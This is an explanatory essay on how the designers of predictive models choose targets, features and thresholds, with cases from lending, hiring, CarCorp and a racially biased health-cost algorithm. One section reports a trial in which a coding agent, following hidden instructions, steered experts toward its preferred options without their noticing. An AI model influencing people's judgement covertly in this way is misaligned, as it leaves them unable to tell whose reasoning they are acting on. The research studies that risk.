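# Predictive models and their designers' choices: success, missing variables, prejudice and appeal

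## What the critics claim, and how a predictive model is made

A predictive model is a procedure that turns recorded facts about a person into a score for some outcome. Its builders usually fit it to past cases where they already know the outcome, looking for the patterns that went with each result. Banks use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan. Judges in parts of the United States consult scores for the chance that a defendant will offend again. Employers, insurers, hospitals, school districts and welfare agencies also use predictive models.

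Critics, several of them data scientists, reject the usual marketing claim that predictive models are objective. They argue that a model is built around somebody's definition of success, that it can use only the variables its builders supply, and that it reproduces the prejudices in past decisions. They add that the people being scored can seldom appeal.

Cathy O'Neil is the best known of these critics. She has a PhD in mathematics from Harvard and left a post at Barnard College for the hedge fund D.E. Shaw shortly before the 2008 financial crisis. In a talk that the Shorenstein Center wrote up as *Cathy O'Neil—Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), she said that she then moved to RiskMetrics, a firm that measured financial risk, where she developed a better way to model credit default swaps and found that nobody cared. She joined the Occupy Wall Street protests and later became a data scientist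 at a start-up, where she predicted who would buy from the travel site Expedia so that advertisers could target them. An investor visiting the start-up said he never wanted to see another advertisement for the University of Phoenix, a for-profit college, because it was not for people like him. O'Neil concluded that her industry was sorting people by class, offering opportunities to some and preying on the rest.

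Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* came out in 2016. That year she also founded ORCAA, a company that audits algorithms, and told the Los Angeles Times that it had no clients. Ten years later she was supplying statistical evidence for lawsuits against large technology companies, according to the SuperDataScience podcast interview *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On, with Dr. Cathy O'Neil* (2026).

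### From past cases to a decision

A model small enough to check by hand helps show what the critics object to. In this invented example, a lender has records of 1,000 finished loans and wants to know which new applicants are creditworthy. Loan records don't include creditworthiness itself, so somebody has to choose a measurable outcome to predict, called the target variable. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the usual choice for this case as the probability that the borrower misses a payment. The lender chooses "missed a payment within two years", or "defaulted" for short. The recorded answer for each past loan is its label, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not.

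Next the lender chooses two features, which are recorded facts that the model takes as input. One is whether the applicant's income is above a certain line, and the other is whether the applicant missed a household bill in the year before applying. These divide the past borrowers into four groups.

| Income | Missed a bill | Past borrowers | Defaulted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | No | 500 | 25 | 5% |
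| Lower | No | 250 | 50 | 20% |
| Higher | Yes | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Lower | Yes | 150 | 90 | 60% |

The score each group should get depends on the objective function, the formula used to compare predictions. A common one adds up the squared differences between scores and labels, and a lower total is better. If a group has *n* borrowers, *k* of them defaulted, and all of them get the score *r*, the group's total is *k*(1 − *r*)² + (*n* − *k*)*r*². Setting the derivative to zero gives *r* = *k*/*n*, the share that defaulted. So a new applicant with a lower income and a missed bill gets 90/150, or 0.6. The whole model here is the last column of the table, and the textbook chapter *Classification* calls a score of this kind "a statistical lookup table".

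Real models have more features, which soon makes a lookup table impractical. Twenty yes-or-no features make more than a million combinations, most of which would contain no past borrowers. Builders therefore fit a formula that approximates the observed shares, such as one where each feature adds or subtracts points. People still choose the target variable, the features and the objective function, and the computer still finds the numbers.

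A score is not yet a decision. The lender also needs a threshold, a score above which it refuses the applicant. Suppose it had set the threshold at 0.5 for the same 1,000 people. It would have refused the 150 borrowers in the bottom row, 60 of whom in fact repaid. Those 60 are false positives, people wrongly flagged. Another 105 borrowers would have received loans and defaulted, and they are false negatives, people wrongly passed over. ("Positive" means only that a case belongs to the class the model looks for. As *Machine Learning Preliminaries* points out, a fraudulent transaction usually counts as positive too.)

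With a threshold of 0.25, the lender would also have refused the borrowers with higher incomes and a missed bill. False positives rise to 130 and false negatives fall to 75. The lender now turns away 16% of the people who would have repaid, up from 7%, and lends to 38% of those who would have defaulted, down from 54%.

The choice of threshold depends on what each kind of error costs, as well as on the data. *Classification* shows that a threshold of 0.5 is right if both kinds of error cost the same. But if a default costs the lender three times as much as a lost good customer, the errors cost 375 units at 0.5 and 355 at 0.25, so the lower threshold is better. Accuracy, the share of people the model gets right, is still greater at the higher threshold, at 83.5% compared with 79.5%. Lending to everybody would have cost 585 units, but it would have been right 80.5% of the time because most people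 repay, so a lender who looked only at accuracy could prefer it to using the model at the lower threshold.

A model is calibrated if people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever group they belong to. Many arguments about fairness depend on this property. In notation close to that of Carnegie Mellon University's *lecture 22*, P(*Y* = 1 | *s*, *A*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *s*), where *Y* is the outcome, *s* the score and *A* the group. Suppose that 150 of the 250 borrowers who score 0.2 are men and 100 are women. If 30 of the men and 20 of the women defaulted, the score matches the default rate in both groups (20%). If 36 men and 14 women defaulted, the score is still correct for the 250 as a whole, but it understates the men's risk (24%) and overstates the women's (14%).

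All of this arithmetic assumes that acting on the prediction doesn't change the outcome. *Classification* warns that it often does. For example, if a college flags a student as likely to drop out and then offers help, the student may stay.

### The cook's definition of success

O'Neil's essay *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms* defines an algorithm as "a system trained on historical data and optimized to some definition of success". This is narrower than the ordinary meaning, which is any set of step-by-step instructions, such as a recipe, but it covers the lender's table and most of what people call predictive models.

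Her standard example is cooking dinner for her family. Her data are the ingredients in the kitchen and the time she has, though she leaves out the packets of ramen noodles because she does not count them as food. She considers a meal a success if her children eat vegetables. In a TED talk that Naked Capitalism transcribed as *Data Scientist Cathy O'Neil* (2017), she added that her youngest son would define success as eating lots of Nutella. Because she is in charge, her definition applies, and over time her dinners are very different from those her son would have made from the same kitchen.

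This example has all the parts of the lender's model. The ramen is a possible input that the builder left out, the vegetables are the target variable, and the label comes from looking at the plates afterwards. Two cooks could each optimize without a mistake in the arithmetic and still serve different meals, which is what O'Neil means when she calls algorithms "opinions embedded in code".

She goes further in the essay and writes that there is "no such thing as a morally neutral algorithm". Caleb Watney of the R Street Institute, a think tank, replied that this is not true of all algorithms. He argued that a program that plays checkers contains no moral dilemma, and that any moral weight an algorithm has comes from its use. Watney has a point about checkers, since nobody loses a job or a loan because of how the program defines success. But his reply does little to defend models that score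 people, because defining success for such a model already involves deciding how it will be used. A designer who chooses "missed a payment" as the target has already decided whose losses count.

### Four claims, and what each would need

The critics' argument is really four claims, and they do not all need the same kind of support.

The designer of a predictive model has to define success, because a model cannot be trained without a target variable and an objective function. Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues (2024), in *FairTargetSim*, a simulator built around a hiring example, add that bias often enters with the definition of the target variable, before anyone has collected data or trained a model. The choice is easy to overlook because, as Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) observe in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, the choices and assumptions behind such decisions are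 often implicit. The lender could have predicted which loans would lose it money, or which borrowers would end up worse off for having borrowed, and either target might rank the same applicants differently. Showing that a particular definition harms someone requires evidence. O'Neil told the Harvard Gazette, in the interview *Don't trust that algorithm*, that the owners of models often define success as their own profit, which need not be good for the person being scored. That is a claim about how owners behave, and only cases can support it. The best-known case is a health algorithm that predicted patients' costs when its purpose was to find the sickest patients.

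The claim about missing variables is partly logical and partly empirical. Two applicants with the same recorded features must get the same score, however much they differ otherwise. The lender does not record savings, so it cannot distinguish an applicant with a year's wages in the bank from one with nothing. But some missing facts would hardly change a prediction while others would change it a great deal, and the only way to find out which is to collect them.

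Whether a model learns past prejudice depends on what the labels record. The objective function scores a model on how closely it matches the labels, so if a prejudiced person produced them, a close fit will tend to repeat the prejudice. O'Neil illustrates this in her TED talk with a thought experiment about Fox News, where more than twenty women had complained of sexual harassment by its founder and said that the company had not allowed them to succeed. Suppose the company trained a hiring model on 21 years of applications and defined success as staying four years and winning at least one promotion. O'Neil argues that the model would filter out women because they do not look like the people who succeeded before. The example shows that this can happen but not how often, so it cannot establish her broader claim in the essay that all algorithms are probably racist, sexist and xenophobic unless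 somebody has treated them not to be. Labels also differ in how much they depend on human judgement. A promotion is a manager's decision, while a missed payment is closer to a plain event, though past discrimination may have shaped the borrower's circumstances.

The mathematics of a predictive model doesn't prevent appeals. The lender could print its four-row table on the application form and let people dispute the entry about the missed bill. Refusing to do so is a policy, and perhaps a matter for the law. O'Neil is writing about institutions when she says that these systems usually come without any way to appeal. She cites teachers who lost jobs or tenure over secret scores. Her dinner example doesn't have this problem, because her children sit at the same table as the cook and can complain.

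### Which models are dangerous

O'Neil objects only to some models. "I actually like algorithms", she said in 99% Invisible's *The Age of the Algorithm*. In her book she singles out those that combine scale, secrecy and the capacity to do harm, and calls them weapons of math destruction. Scale matters because a bad design decision that would hurt a few people in one office becomes unfair to a whole population. If one lender uses the table above, the 130 good customers it turns away can try elsewhere, unless every other lender has bought the same table.

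She uses the criteria to judge how much scrutiny a model needs. She told the Los Angeles Times that a widespread and secret model "had better be obviously not destructive", and that a widespread model that could do damage has to be transparent.

Owen King, a researcher in data ethics, accepts the three criteria in Loyola University Chicago's review of *Weapons of Math Destruction* but notes that they explain little. They don't identify a single cause or kind of damage, and the damage is typically accidental, so "weapons" is a slightly misleading word. King also remarks that such models are easier to recognize by their effects than by their causes. This is a practical problem because, if harm is part of the definition, a regulator may have to wait for harm to occur before applying it.

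By July 2026 O'Neil had shifted her emphasis to secrecy, the absence of anyone responsible for checking results or answering for mistakes, and people's lack of choice about using the system. When SuperDataScience asked her whether newer technology called for a sequel to the book, she answered that these things, rather than complexity, make an algorithm terrifying. Even a flow chart or a simple regression can be terrifying in this sense. The scores that frighten her most, which rate the risk that a defendant will offend again, are sometimes just questionnaires with the points added up.

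Only secrecy appears on both lists by name. The two additions describe the organization that uses the model, so reading the code is not enough. Before anyone is harmed, an outsider can check them by asking who is responsible for a wrong score and whether a person may decline to be scored. O'Neil argues that code alone is not enough in Frazier and O'Neil (2026), *Let's Do the Science! Talking Algorithms with Cathy O'Neill*, where she explains why context as well as code determines whether a system causes harm. She now describes her job as auditing bureaucracies.

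## How a goal becomes something a model can predict

Most organizations start with a goal, such as hiring good employees or admitting promising students. Problem formulation is turning that goal into a target variable that a model can predict from data. Passi and Barocas (2019) argue in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that a project's fairness often depends as much on this step as on any property of the finished model. Most fairness assessments skip this step and start with the model.

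### From "good employee" to a number

Passi and Barocas give the example of an employer that wants personable salespeople. The employer has no record of how personable its past employees were and no obvious way to measure this. It does record sales, so it may define a good employee as one with high sales figures. Its hiring problem then becomes predicting each applicant's sales.

To turn "good salespeople sell a lot" into a target variable, the employer has to decide which sales count, over what period, and whether the model should predict an amount or only whether the amount passes a cut-off. These details can change who counts as good. Suppose one salesperson sells $600,000 a year in a district where her predecessor sold $650,000, and another sells $450,000 where his predecessor sold $300,000. If the target is "sells more than $500,000 a year", she gets the label 1 and he gets 0. If it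 is "sells more than the last person did", the labels swap.

Sales are also only one possible target. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multi-Target Multiplicity* that the same employer could predict how well an applicant will work with others, or whether customers will enjoy dealing with the applicant. Even a lender predicting default, which seems an obvious target, must decide how many months of missed payments count as default.

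Some prediction targets look unfair as soon as they are stated. In "financial-aid leveraging", colleges across the United States predict how large a discount it would take to win each applicant from a competitor. Passi and Barocas quote a 2005 article in The Atlantic that gives an example. A college can give one needy student a full scholarship of $20,000 a year, or it can split the money among four wealthier students who will each pay the remaining $15,000. Over four years, the split brings in 4 × 4 × $15,000, or $240,000. One writer on the ethics of data mining blames the college's goal for the result, while another thinks the technique invites such questions. Passi and Barocas find both explanations incomplete, because people have to turn a vague goal into a working prediction problem, and they settle many of the ethical questions as they do so.

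### Three ways a target can disadvantage a group

Barocas and the legal scholar Andrew Selbst described three ways in a 2016 article, which Passi and Barocas summarize. All three can produce what US law calls disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms a group with a protected characteristic.

The quality an employer predicts may be more common in one group than in another. If the top sellers are mostly people who can travel five nights a week, a model that predicts sales will pass over many people with small children, and probably more women than men. An employer can have a sound reason to want the quality, so the disparity alone is not illegal discrimination. But if the employer picks a target because it tracks sex or race, that is disparate treatment, which is hard to prove when the target looks neutral. An employer may also choose a target in good faith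 when another would have served the business at least as well with less disparity.

The records may be less accurate for some people than for others. Arrest records used to measure crime are a common example. In the sales office, suppose the company books every shared deal under the senior seller's name, and most of the junior sellers are women. The women's recorded sales will then be too low, and a model fitted to those figures will underrate similar applicants.

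Even if every label is correct, the target may be harder to predict for one group than for another. Sales figures from a previous job might be a good predictor of how applicants who have worked in sales will perform, but applicants from other careers have no such figures, so the model would make more mistakes about them.

These problems need different remedies. Correcting the sales ledger would fix the women's labels but would not help parents who can't travel. Better features might help the people changing careers. Choosing another target could help with any of the three problems, so Passi and Barocas see the choice of target as both a source of unfairness and a way to avoid it.

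### How one company chose its target

To find out how people make this choice at work, one of the two researchers worked as a data scientist from June to November 2017 at a large US e-commerce and media company that the study calls DataVector. The data science team had eight to eleven members. The fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews and over 400 pages of notes.

The project they describe belonged to a subsidiary, CarCorp (also a pseudonym). CarCorp collected the details of people who wanted to finance a car but had low credit scores (300 to 600) or little credit history. Its customers were the car dealers who bought these details, known as leads, rather than the people who needed the loans. Brian, a project manager, wanted to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

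At first nobody agreed on what made a lead good. Some people said it depended on salary, others on whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. Everyone on the business side could accept that a good lead brought the dealer business, so quality became "financeability", meaning that the dealer could get the person a loan. But dealers had different approval processes, so one dealer might finance somebody another would reject. The two teams therefore decided to predict each dealer's decision and send each lead to the dealer most likely to approve a loan.

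CarCorp handled close to two million leads in 2017, but few dealers reported which ones they had approved, because they had little to gain from doing so. The data scientists said they could not match leads with dealers without data on these decisions, and they told the business team to start collecting it. Meanwhile, both teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had.

They chose credit scores, which weigh heavily in dealers' decisions. CarCorp did not have exact scores either. The Fair Credit Reporting Act prohibited it from getting them from a credit bureau without each person's explicit consent, and people had no reason to give it to a company that did not lend. But for about a tenth of its leads, CarCorp had a score range, such as 476 to 525, from affiliates or other agencies. The new plan was to learn from these leads how to predict the range for everyone else.

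The affiliates' credit score ranges did not line up, though. One affiliate might use 476–525 where another used 451–500 and 501–550. While Alex, a data scientist, was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts offered a shortcut: market analysis and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of approval. A good lead came to mean a person with a credit score above 500, so Alex could sort people into two classes and ignore most of the overlaps.

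This did not help with the range from 476 to 525, which held too many people to ignore, some on each side of the line. Accuracy mattered most for this group, because CarCorp's business depended on finding the people just above the line. At best, Alex's models did slightly better than a coin flip. Free tax data by zip code made no difference. The credit bureau Experian sold richer data, but Alex could not tell whether it would help without buying it, and the team decided not to. Two months later the project stopped.

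Alex blamed the data, while Ron, a business analyst, blamed the population. He said people with good credit are much alike, but there are "a thousand reasons" for bad credit, such as gambling, divorce or an unstable income in the past, and CarCorp had no way to record most of them. By this time the discussion was about why it is hard to sort people around a score of 500 and no longer about what makes a lead good.

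Each substitution made sense given the one before it, and each changed who stood to benefit. If the model had predicted dealers' decisions, nearly everyone would have had some chance of reaching a dealer, but it would also have repeated the dealers' past preferences. With the cut-off at 500, people below it might never have reached a dealer, even if dealers had financed people like them in the past, but dealers might have considered some applicants above 500 whom they used to overlook. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is clearly fairer, and they did not find anyone at the company openly debating the question. Missing data, cost and the need for a task a model could perform influenced the choice much more than fairness did.

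One abandoned project cannot show how common this is, although Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in several others at the same company. The project still complicates O'Neil's example of the cook, who knows what she wants from dinner before she starts, because CarCorp's definition of success came out of a series of workarounds and it would be hard to name the person who chose it.

### Why a good test result can hide a bad target

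Suppose Alex's model had put 95% of people on the correct side of 500. CarCorp would have known how well the model predicted credit scores, but not whether those people were good leads. Social scientists would say the model's construct validity was still unknown. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as creditworthiness or depression, and a measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the intended construct.

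Psychologists developed this idea in the 1950s, and Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied it to algorithmic fairness in 2021. They argued that an observable measure can fail to represent the concept behind it, and that designers can notice this only if they state the assumptions connecting the two, according to *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026). Britain's Department for Work and Pensions relied on such an assumption when it used an algorithm to look for fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the department used "the claim contains an inaccuracy" instead, which treats honest mistakes as cheating. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) reports that independent investigators later found that the algorithm's errors fell unevenly by age and disability.

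Builders normally check a model by setting aside some past cases and comparing its predictions with their labels. This check cannot expose a bad target if those labels have the same fault as the training labels. The sales office, for example, might employ 100 men and 100 women, with 40 good sellers in each group. Its ledger might show all 40 of those men as good but only 20 of the women, because the other 20 had their deals booked under somebody else's name. A model that reproduced the ledger perfectly would then score higher on the check than one that recognized every good seller.

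| Model | Accuracy against the ledger | Accuracy against the truth | Good women recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the ledger | 100% | 90% | 20 of 40 |
| Recognizes good sellers | 90% | 100% | 40 of 40 |

The company can calculate accuracy only against the ledger, so it will prefer the worse model. Separate results for men and women would mislead it further, because the worse model matches the ledger perfectly for both sexes, while the better one appears to make 20 mistakes, all about women. More data from the same ledger would not help. Passi and Barocas point out that when the training and test data share the same mislabeling, there is no way to know when the model is wrong.

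### Checking for the wrong target

Coston, a statistician at Berkeley, proposes a check that does not need the true labels. It tests discriminant validity, the requirement that a measure not capture something it was not meant to. A depression questionnaire lacks discriminant validity if it identifies anxious people just as well as depressed ones. Coston applies the same reasoning to a predictive model by checking whether it predicts acceptable stand-ins for the goal better than it predicts something it should not, such as race.

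When there are several acceptable outcomes, the analyst first recalibrates the score separately for each outcome, including the forbidden one, to turn it into a probability of that outcome. For each person, the analyst then works out how far each probability was from what happened, and ranks the outcomes from best predicted (1) to worst. Finally, the analyst averages the rank of the forbidden outcome over everyone. If the model predicted all the outcomes equally well, this average would be (*M* + 2)/2, where *M* is the number of acceptable outcomes, or 2.5 when *M* is 3. A model passes only if its average is so far above this figure that it would rarely occur by chance. A model that fails may still be valid, because the sample may have been too small to show it.

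Coston tried this on records from the Law School Admission Council. The model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, cumulative grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed easily for gender, which it predicted worse than all three outcomes for 45.7% of students and better than all three for only 2.4%. It did not pass for race, which was recorded only as white or non-white and was predicted better than all three for 91% of students. Coston also trained a model to hide race. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with race, compared with 0.39 for the original model, but it did not pass either.

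Failing the test for race does not show that a model has detected anybody's race, because 93% of the students were white. Coston's measure of error is log loss, which is −ln *p* when the model gave probability *p* to what actually happened. A model with no information about individual students could give each one a 93% probability of being white, and its loss for each white student would be −ln 0.93, or about 0.07. For first-year grades, it could do no better than a probability of 50%, which gives a loss of about 0.69. So a score with no information in it would very probably fail the test for race as well.

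Another of Coston's figures, the AUC, is more informative. It is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of one class than to a randomly chosen member of the other, and it does not depend on how common each class is. The original model's AUC was 0.63 for first-year grades, which Coston had trained it to predict, and 0.89 for race, so it did separate students by race much better than by success. For the model trained to hide race, failing the test is much weaker evidence.

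Coston also examined COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will offend again, using records from Broward County, Florida. The acceptable outcome was re-arrest within two years, which Coston used only for illustration because it is a poor measure of crime. COMPAS failed when the forbidden outcome was being under 25, and narrowly failed when it was being Black, with a *p*-value of 0.0255 against a limit of 0.025. The AUC was 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black, so the score identified young defendants about as well as it identified those who would be re-arrested. Coston warns that passing would not have vindicated the score, since a model can predict re-arrest better than it predicts age and still be a bad guide to crime.

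### When several targets are defensible

Coston's test can rule out some bad targets, but an organization may still have several reasonable ones. Watson-Daniels and colleagues devised a way to measure how much depends on the choice among them. Many models can predict the same target almost equally well and still disagree about individuals, so the researchers consider every model with an error of at most *L* + *ε*, where *L* is the best model's error and *ε* is a small tolerance.

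Suppose a clinic has 100 places on a program and gives them to the patients with the highest scores. If 15 of those patients would lose their places under at least one of the other good models, the ambiguity is 15%. If the number of places weren't fixed, two models could disagree about many people merely because one selected more patients.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues also let the target vary, comparing models that may each predict a different reasonable target or a combination of targets. They tried this on data released by the researchers who had studied the health algorithm that predicted cost. The choice of target could change considerably more decisions than the choice among models that predict a single target about equally well. For a patient near the cut-off, the designers' choice of target can therefore matter more than the model's accuracy.

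The method also gives the lowest and highest shares of places that a particular group could receive under the models it covers. An organization could use it to look for a defensible target with less disparity before committing to one.

### When an AI agent helps to choose

CarCorp's staff at least argued about their target. Analysts now give much of this work to AI agents, which write and run the code. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the expert still decides what to measure. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, a randomized trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what.

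The participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had to estimate how a subsidized advice service had affected farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend extending or closing it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the cooperative's board wanted productivity to rise by about 3–4%. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) explains that productivity could be measured as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost. Besides picking a measure, the participants had to choose a comparison method, which farms to cover and how to weight them. Experts could defend either option for each choice.

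Unknown to the participants, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor in each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Zhang and Coston put the figure at 92% for the outcome measure alone. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant took a position, so many participants probably had no opinion to begin with. But KIberblick reports that participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

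When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked participants for their reasons, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A manager who asked these analysts why they defined productivity as they did would have heard a reasonable answer but learned little about where it came from.

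The evidence about the final recommendation is weaker. The agent's preference for extending or closing the service shifted recommendations by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, however, the four coin flips on the earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent may therefore be able to affect an analyst's conclusion by influencing what the analyst measures, without arguing about the conclusion itself.

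The trial had only one task, using synthetic data in a field unfamiliar to the participants, and nearly a third of them had no more than two years' experience of analysis. The researchers registered their plan after the first 17 people had started. Participants had to estimate a program's effect, and choosing a target for a predictive model may work differently. Most importantly, the agent was instructed to take a side, unlike an ordinary agent. Even so, when the researchers ran an agent without that instruction, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs, so its users would have encountered a consistent tendency that nobody had deliberately set.

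IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. On these figures, an organization that banned agents to protect its analysts' judgment would get slower work with many more mistakes. Checking the agent's work for mistakes would not solve the problem either, because both options in each decision were defensible.

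A different agent might have had different preferences. In February 2026, Bertran and colleagues reported on AI analysts that worked without human help. According to Zhang and Coston's summary, the analysts reached different estimates and conclusions from the same data and hypothesis, even though the researchers had fixed the exact quantity to estimate. Changing the underlying model, or the kind of analyst the prompt told it to be, shifted the conclusions, even among analyses that passed an audit of their methods. The conclusions would presumably have varied more if the analysts had also chosen the outcome.

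Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the best argument for each option, or ask for the analyst's view before offering their own. For a predictive model, the agent could set out several targets and say who would gain or lose under each before it writes any code. At CarCorp, that would have meant telling the team that people with scores below 500 might never reach a dealer.

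## A health algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-known case of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. Large health systems run "high-risk care management" programs that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. These programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to help decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used.

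The researchers studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Their main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all of them insured. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from one year to produce a risk score for the next. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the program automatically. For each patient above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent the primary care doctor background information and asked whether the patient would benefit from enrolling.

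Outsiders can rarely study a commercial algorithm this closely. They can often show that its results differ between groups, but they have to guess why. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective function, as well as medical records showing what happened to the patients afterwards. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their analysis.

### Sicker at the same score

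At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score, as measured by laboratory tests and blood pressure readings. The gap in HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points, which earlier research links to a 30% difference in mortality.

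Comparing enrollment figures would not have revealed the problem. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so the algorithm might have seemed to favor them. But Black patients in the sample were also sicker, averaging 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for White patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated what share of the patients above the cut-off would have been Black without the gap. They compared a White patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally healthy, at which point 46.5% of those above it were Black. This figure shows how large the gap was, but a real algorithm probably could not close it completely, because the swaps relied on patients' actual health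 during the year the algorithm was meant to predict.

### Why the score looked fair

The algorithm was built to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year, and its scores were well calibrated to cost for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

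Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference was $1,144.

For example, suppose that full treatment costs $2,000 a year for each chronic condition. Anna, who is White, has four conditions and gets all the care she needs, so her care costs $8,000. Denise, who is Black, has the same four conditions but often can't leave work for appointments, so her care costs $1,800 less, or $6,200. If the model predicts both costs perfectly and the program accepts everyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000, Anna will get in but Denise won't. With a fifth condition, Denise's care would cost $8,200 and she would get in. She needs one more condition than Anna to get the same help, the same gap that Obermeyer and colleagues found at the 97th percentile.

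The same thing can be written in symbols. Let *R* be the score, *C* the cost and *H* the number of chronic conditions, and let E stand for an average. The hospital's data showed, approximately, that

E[*C* | *R*, Black] = E[*C* | *R*, White], but E[*H* | *R*, Black] > E[*H* | *R*, White].

If sicker patients cost more, and one group costs less than the other at every level of illness, then people in that group must be sicker than people in the other group who cost the same. A more accurate cost model would have had the same problem.

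Earlier research suggests several reasons for the difference in spending. Even insured patients may struggle to get care if they are poor, because they may lack transportation or have to look after children. The relationship between doctor and patient also matters. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. At the hospital in the study, Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which would be consistent with their getting care late.

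### Three targets, three groups of patients

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only the target variable. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The researchers trained each model on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table shows what share of each outcome came from patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

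| Target variable | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, but none did badly on the others. The models differ by at most 4.4 percentage points in any of the three outcome columns, but the share of Black patients in the top group is nearly twice as high under the third model as under the first. A hospital that compared the models only on predictive performance could easily have missed this difference, which is the most important one.

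The researchers call this problem label choice bias, meaning unfairness that arises because the target variable differs from what the decision is meant to serve. The table is also a more realistic guide than the 46.5% figure to how much changing the target can achieve, because its models used only information available in advance.

### What the doctors corrected

The algorithm did not determine enrollment by itself. Doctors could consider anyone above the 55th percentile, and they knew things about their patients that the algorithm did not use. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black.

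To judge how much the doctors' decisions had changed who was enrolled, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a hospital that enrolled the same proportion of patients at each percentile of the score but picked them at random. Black patients made up 18.3% of those enrolled in the simulation. They concluded that doctors had corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference between the actual and simulated shares could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.83). Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each percentile would have raised the Black share to 26.9%. Ignoring the original score and enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health overall would have raised it to 29.2%.

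Some of the enrollment pattern came from administrative conditions rather than doctors' judgment. For example, patients had to live outside a nursing home and keep the same insurance plan.

### The case for predicting cost

Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice of target reasonable. Care management programs exist partly to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs may offer the largest savings. Insurance claims record costs in detail for every patient, whereas no single number measures health. The choice was also standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms in 2016, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Nonprofit hospitals, academics and government agencies had also built similar models.

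But even a hospital that cared only about saving money would have good reason to predict avoidable costs rather than total costs. Care management saves money mainly by preventing the sudden crises that put people in the hospital, but it increases spending on primary care and help at home. In the label experiments, predicting avoidable costs raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

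Chronic conditions are also an imperfect target. The program does the most good if it takes the patients who would benefit most. It is hard to estimate how much better a patient would do with the program than without it, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. A model that predicts chronic conditions relies on the same assumption. If some very sick patients would gain little from an extra nurse, while others could avoid a hospital stay, then even with a perfect prediction of illness, the program would give some of its help to the wrong people.

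### Repairing the algorithm

After finishing the study, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data set of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. It found the same problem, with Black patients having 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients after adjustment for risk score. The result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one hospital, and the manufacturer had no obvious reason to want to confirm it.

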